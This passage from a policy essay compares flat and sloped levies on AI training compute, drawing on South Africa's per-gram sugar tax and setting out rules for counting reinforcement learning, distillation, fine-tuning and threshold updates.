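Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference compute. The model attempts a problem several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely. The model does the same calculations when it writes an attempt as when it answers a customer, and it changes only when the training program adjusts its parameters.

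A levy could therefore miss much of the compute if it counted only what is used to adjust the model. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating it, so generation accounts for a quarter of the total if the model is trained on every attempt. If it generates ten attempts for each one it is trained on, generation accounts for 77%. Such a levy would give developers a reason to generate many attempts and train on only the best.

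The share can be even larger when a model other than the one being trained writes the answers. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes training a small model to suggest ideas to a larger one. In a typical 413-second step, the larger model took about 300 seconds to write answers, a judge took 85 seconds to score them, and updating the small model took about 10 seconds.

Whether the levy counts reinforcement learning matters more now that it uses a large part of the training budget. According to Ord, reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the compute used to train the first reasoning models. A July 2025 chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A model that used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for each would be well above a 10²⁶ threshold if the levy counted both, but below it if the levy counted only pretraining.

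If the levy did count reinforcement learning, a developer close to the threshold might do less of it and let the finished model reason for longer. Ord estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Epoch AI considers the evidence for this thin, because it comes largely from company charts without full scales, and training methods have probably improved since then. The developer would still have to fit some reinforcement learning under the threshold, because it teaches a model to make good use of long reasoning.

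The boundary between training and inference is hardest to draw when a company trains on answers it has already given to customers. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per query, a product with a billion queries a day uses 10²⁵ FLOP in ten days. If the levy counted all of this as training, it would apply to any popular product whose answers the company reused, but if it counted none, a company could produce training data and call it ordinary use. MIRI's proposal has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for training after pretraining, but inspectors would still have to decide which computing counted toward that limit.

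A tax on tokens, like the one in Casar's bill, would have the opposite effect, encouraging companies to train more and generate shorter answers. At 2%, the effect would be weak. The tax would make the extra inference 2% more expensive and so lower the break-even point by about 2%, while the $500 million levy raises it nearly fivefold for the company planning 10²⁶ FLOP. A tax on token sales would also not cover the tokens that a company generates for its own training.

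## Sloped levies and rules for counting compute

A flat levy would leave the largest training runs unchanged, but a sloped levy would affect them too because it charges for each unit above the threshold. South Africa has taxed the sugar in soft drinks this way since April 2018, the month Britain began charging its stepped levy.

### South Africa's tax on each gram of sugar

South Africa's Health Promotion Levy exempts the first 4 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres and charges for each gram above that. The rate was initially 2.1 South African cents a gram and has been 2.21 cents since April 2019, according to *Alcohol and SSB excise tax in South Africa* (Vellios, 2026). A litre of cola with 10.6 grams per 100 ml contains 66 grams above the exempt amount, so the levy on it was initially 66 × 2.1 cents, or R1.39. Removing one gram per 100 ml saved the maker 21 cents a litre. In Britain, the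 same cut reduced the levy only if it took the drink below a threshold.

The government had first proposed to tax every gram of sugar, which would have added a tax of about 20% of the price of the most popular soft drink. After the industry objected, the government exempted the first 4 grams, which cut the tax to 10% or 11% of the price, as Stacey, Mudara and colleagues (2019) explain in *Sugar-based beverage taxes and beverage prices*.

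The varnish model predicts that makers well above the line will all cut by the same modest amount. Many South African companies cut much further. Stacey and colleagues found brands that went from over 10 grams of sugar to well below 5, and concluded that large changes in recipes may not require large jumps in tax. BusinessTech's *This is how much sugar is packed into South Africa's favourite fizzy drinks* lists label figures from 2023 for 58 drinks. Of these, 19 had 4 grams or less, 27 had more than 8, and only 12 fell in between. Fanta Orange had 3.6 grams and several iced teas had exactly 4.0, while Coca-Cola had 10.6.

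The model probably goes wrong because it leaves out the fixed cost of changing a recipe. A company that has to develop a new version and risk annoying its customers may as well reformulate all the way to the threshold, while one unwilling to change its flagship product won't remove even one gram. Some firms may also have treated the threshold as a notch, as small South African firms seem to do with their income tax.

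The levy can't fully explain the new recipes, though, because Sprite had 3.1 grams of sugar and going below 4 saves no tax. Coca-Cola attributed the recipes to a global strategy and said it had cut the average sugar in its South African drinks by 26% between 2016 and 2018, according to IOL's *Coke says sugar reduction not linked to tax*. But those cuts came in the two years after the government announced the levy, and the industry was fighting it, so Coca-Cola's denial of a link is weak evidence.

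A tax on makers that rises with sugar content also doesn't guarantee that sugary drinks will go up in price more than low-sugar ones. Stacey and colleagues found that fizzy drink prices rose by about R1 a litre on average, and that low-sugar drinks rose about as much as sugary ones. Even brands that had dropped below 4 grams of sugar, and so owed nothing, became more expensive.

### How far sugar fell

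Estimates of the fall in sugar range from 8% to 51%, partly because researchers measured different things. *Changes in beverage purchases following the announcement and implementation of South Africa's Health Promotion Levy* (Stacey, Edoka and colleagues, 2021) used the purchases of about 3,000 households. Sugar from drinks in the taxable categories, which include diet versions, fell 35%, from 16.3 grams per person per day before the announcement to 10.6 in the levy's first year. Purchases had been rising, so the fall was 51% when measured against a continuation of that trend. Nearly half of this larger estimate is projected growth that didn't happen.

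The lowest figure comes from *Taxed and untaxed beverage intake by South African young adults* (Essman, Taillie and colleagues, 2021). The researchers surveyed about 2,500 people in Langa, a low-income township near Cape Town, on what they had eaten and drunk the day before, and repeated the survey a year later. Sugar from taxed drinks fell by 9 grams a day, but sugar from untaxed drinks rose by 5, so the total fell by only 8%. Some of that rise must come from drinks that had been reformulated to fall below the tax threshold but still contained nearly 4 grams of sugar per 100 ml.

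Cejka, Piek and Waseem (2026), in *Heterogeneous welfare effects of corrective taxes*, used the tax returns of manufacturers and importers. In the busiest month of the year, sugar in taxable drinks fell from about 20,000 tonnes in 2018 to 11,000 in 2022, while sugar in all drinks on the returns fell from 42,000 to 35,000. Neither of their headline results, a 33% fall in taxed sugar and a 15% rise in untaxed sugar, is reliable. They calculated the 33% as a share of the sugar in all drinks, though taxable drinks held only about half of it. Their total for 2018, 542,000 tonnes, is more than twelve times the busiest month's figure. The returns began after the levy did, so they miss any earlier response.

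*Decomposing consumer and producer effects on sugar from beverage purchases* (2022) found that sugar from all the drinks South African households bought fell by 32% per person, compared with 30% in Britain. But in South Africa, new recipes alone would have produced only 34% of the fall, and changes in what people bought would have produced 71%, with other changes offsetting the excess. In Britain, new recipes produced nearly 80% of the fall, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies.

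The contrast between Britain and South Africa is weak evidence that stepped levies change recipes while sloped levies change what people buy. Britain's levy was much larger relative to the price of a cheap drink, and sales of the most sugary drinks were already falling there when they were rising in South Africa. South Africa also has more poor households, and they cut back the most. Stacey and colleagues warn against judging the two designs by comparing the countries.

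*Simulating international tax designs on sugar-sweetened beverages in Mexico* (Salgado Hernández and Ng, 2021) compares sloped and threshold-based taxes in a single market. At the same average tax burden, both designs cut sugar by about as much as Mexico's per-litre tax if no company changed its recipes, and by up to twice as much if companies did. But the researchers had to assume how far companies would reformulate, and the shape of the tax might affect that.

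### Four charges on the same training runs

For AI, the shape of a levy affects which developers respond as well as how much. The table compares four charges on the same developers, using the earlier cost formula with k set to $4 billion for every run. The first charge is a flat $500 million on each run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The other three have a rate of $100 million per 10²⁶ FLOP. The second applies to the part of each run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the third to every operation, and the fourth to the part of a developer's yearly total above 10²⁶ FLOP. All the rates are invented.

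| Planned training in a year | Flat charge per run | Excess of each run | Every operation | Excess of yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 2 × 10²⁵ | no change, pays $0 | no change, pays $0 | cuts 3%, pays $19m | no change, pays $0 |
| Four runs of 8 × 10²⁵ | no change, pays $0 | no change, pays $0 | cuts 9%, pays $291m | cuts 9%, pays $191m |
| One run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ | cuts 33%, pays $0 | cuts 15%, pays $27m | cuts 15%, pays $127m | cuts 15%, pays $27m |
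| One run of 10²⁷ | no change, pays $500m | cuts 49%, pays $409m | cuts 49%, pays $509m | cuts 49%, pays $409m |

The flat charge raises $500 million and reduces total training compute by 3%. The charge on the excess of each run raises $436 million and reduces total compute by 34%, almost entirely because it gives the largest developer a reason to cut. The 34% figure depends on k, and the largest developer probably has the most to lose from a weaker model. If its k were $40 billion, it would cut its run by only 11%.

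A charge on only the compute above the threshold creates a kink in the cost schedule, so some bunching would remain. In this example, developers planning to use between 10²⁶ and about 1.14 × 10²⁶ FLOP would stop at the threshold. Under the flat charge, that range extends to 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Neither charge on single runs applies to a developer with four runs of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although that developer uses more than twice as much compute as one with a single run of 1.5 × 10²⁶. A charge on the yearly total covers both developers. But a developer could spread a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP evenly across New Year and stay below the threshold in each year. Counting compute over any twelve-month period would make this harder. Charging for every operation would remove the threshold, but everyone who trains a model would then have to file a return. A university project of 10²¹ FLOP would owe $1,000, which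 might be less than the cost of the paperwork.

Unlike the flat levy, a sloped levy has the drawback of giving the largest developers a reason to replace training with longer reasoning at inference.

### Which operations count

All of these charges need a definition of training compute. The EU's AI Act counts "cumulative" compute, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, but leaves many details open.

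Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count everything a developer spends on making a model, including training its teacher model, creating its data and training versions that the developer later discards. They point out that DeepSeek's figure of less than $6 million for V3 leaves out R1, a reasoning model that served as a teacher. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended leaving out discarded versions. If a developer trained three versions at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and kept the best, the Forum's rule would count 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the paper's would count 1.8 × 10²⁶.

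*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of a model that the developer deploys, unless a specific exclusion applies. Computation spent on discarded versions would presumably not count.

Casper and colleagues exempt models and data that other developers give away, because anyone can use them and records of how they were made are often poor. To stop a developer from releasing a half-finished model to get this exemption, they suggest still counting anything the same developer released in the six months or so before it began the new model.

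The exception matters for distillation. In the earlier example, training the teacher took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, producing its output took 6 × 10²⁵, and training the student took 3.6 × 10²⁵.

| Source of the teacher | Compute counted for the student (FLOP) | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own private model | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | yes |
| Developer's own open model, released three months before | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | yes |
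| Developer's own open model, released a year before | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | no |
| Another developer's open model | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | no |
| Another company's closed model, used for a fee | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | no |

The last row is my reading of a rule that counts what a developer buys but does not explicitly address the seller's own training costs.

 Casper and colleagues would count models made jointly by companies in a formal partnership as the work of one developer.

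Later changes to a model raise a similar problem. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and adds 2.9 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.19 × 10²⁶, but the addition is only 32% of the original, so a levy that copied this rule would charge nobody. The one-third rule is also a threshold, so a company planning to add 35% would have a reason to add less.

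Casper and colleagues would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers aren't penalized for it. A levy would give developers a reason to describe ordinary training as safety work, much as tobacco companies relabelled cigarette tobacco. The proposed remedy is an itemized report in which the developer justifies each exemption to an auditor.

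### Double counting, records and revenue lines

Counting a teacher's compute for every student taxes it repeatedly, but how much this adds to the bill depends on the levy's shape. If a developer trained the teacher above and three students, the charge on each run's excess would total about $1.1 billion. The charge on the yearly total would be about $490 million if all the work fell in one year, because each operation would count once. A levy on single models could get a similar result by giving students credit for tax already paid on their teacher, as value-added tax does for a company's purchases.

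Poor records are harder to fix. When a developer buys answers from a closed model, Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on the market price of compute. At DeepSeek's rental price, for instance, $3 million of answers can't have taken much more than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate, unless the seller had cheaper compute or sold at a loss.

Erben and colleagues recommend requiring two calculations for a developer's own runs, one from the model's size and data and the other from the chips. For DeepSeek-V3, 2.788 million chip-hours at about 990 trillion operations a second could have produced at most 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 16-bit numbers. The model's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the 6 × parameters × tokens rule. That is 33% of the maximum, a believable rate for a large cluster. The per-token figure from DeepSeek's engineers gives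 a slightly higher total, 3.7 × 10²⁴. If DeepSeek had reported 10²⁴, the rate would have been 10%, and an auditor would have had good reason to question the report.

Counting errors would remain, but a sloped levy would make them less expensive. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates within 30%, so a developer that used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could report 9.5 × 10²⁵. This would save it $500 million under the flat levy, but only $20 million under the charge on the excess.

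Keeping detailed accounts of compute is a burden for small developers, and some venture investors argue for thresholds based on revenue instead. Companies already keep audited accounts of their revenue, and a revenue threshold would spare a start-up that trains a large model before it has many customers. Investors who back such start-ups stand to gain from this. A revenue threshold would also exempt a well-funded laboratory that trains a very capable model and sells nothing, and it would give companies near the threshold a reason to hold down or reclassify their AI revenue.

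Casper and colleagues propose separate thresholds for compute and development cost, and crossing either one would trigger the rules. A developer could lower its compute by paying people to write training data, or lower its costs by generating the data with a model, but it would struggle to do both. This avoids the weakness of the 2022 chip rule, which Nvidia escaped by getting under one of two limits. Revenue seems more useful for deciding who must file detailed accounts than who owes the levy.

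### Moving the line

A fixed threshold or rate goes out of date. South Africa scheduled an increase in its sugar levy for April 2022, postponed it for a year and then dropped it until at least 2026, after heavy lobbying. Cejka and colleagues estimate that inflation had cut the levy's real value by at least 22% by 2023. The 2026 Budget left it unchanged again, and sugar cane growers renewed their calls to scrap it, according to the Sunday Independent's *Alcohol and tobacco taxes to rise with inflation*. If the original law had tied the rate to inflation, the government would not have needed to win support for an increase every year.

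There are reasons to move a compute threshold in either direction. Erben and colleagues note that better training methods are a reason to lower it, since developers can build equally capable models with less compute. Society's growing ability to cope with such models and the limited number of models that officials can examine are reasons to raise it. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, so that it covers roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it twice a year.

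One option they discuss is a line set at a tenth of the largest known training run. If the largest run is 10²⁷ FLOP and grows fivefold in a year, the line rises from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶. The yearly reset in Sanders's bill would instead lower the line as methods improve. A threefold improvement in that year would take it from 10²⁶ to about 3.3 × 10²⁵, a factor of 15 below the other line. A line tied to the largest run suits a levy on whoever is at the frontier, while a falling line suits a levy on a particular level of capability.

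A rising line also gives developers a reason to wait. At fivefold growth, a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP that is above the line today would be below it in about eight months. The line would also depend on figures that leading developers prefer to keep secret. Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall trend in frontier compute, which a single unusual run would affect less.

Long notice would help developers plan, but frontier training compute would keep growing in the meantime. The UK government gave drinks companies just over two years to prepare for the 4.5-gram threshold. If frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, it would rise 25-fold in two years, compared with about 2.2-fold in six months. Developers probably need less notice than drinks companies, because they can change the size of a run until shortly before it starts. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically decide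 how much compute to use three to four weeks before training begins. Data centres take much longer to plan, so a developer that has already paid for one has less room to adjust.

The shape of the levy affects how much notice of a threshold change is fair. Suppose a government lowers the threshold from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP just after a developer has finished a run of 9.9 × 10²⁵, and the new threshold applies to that run. The developer would owe $500 million under the flat levy, but $49 million under the charge on the excess. With the charge on the excess, the government could therefore move the threshold more often while disrupting fewer plans.
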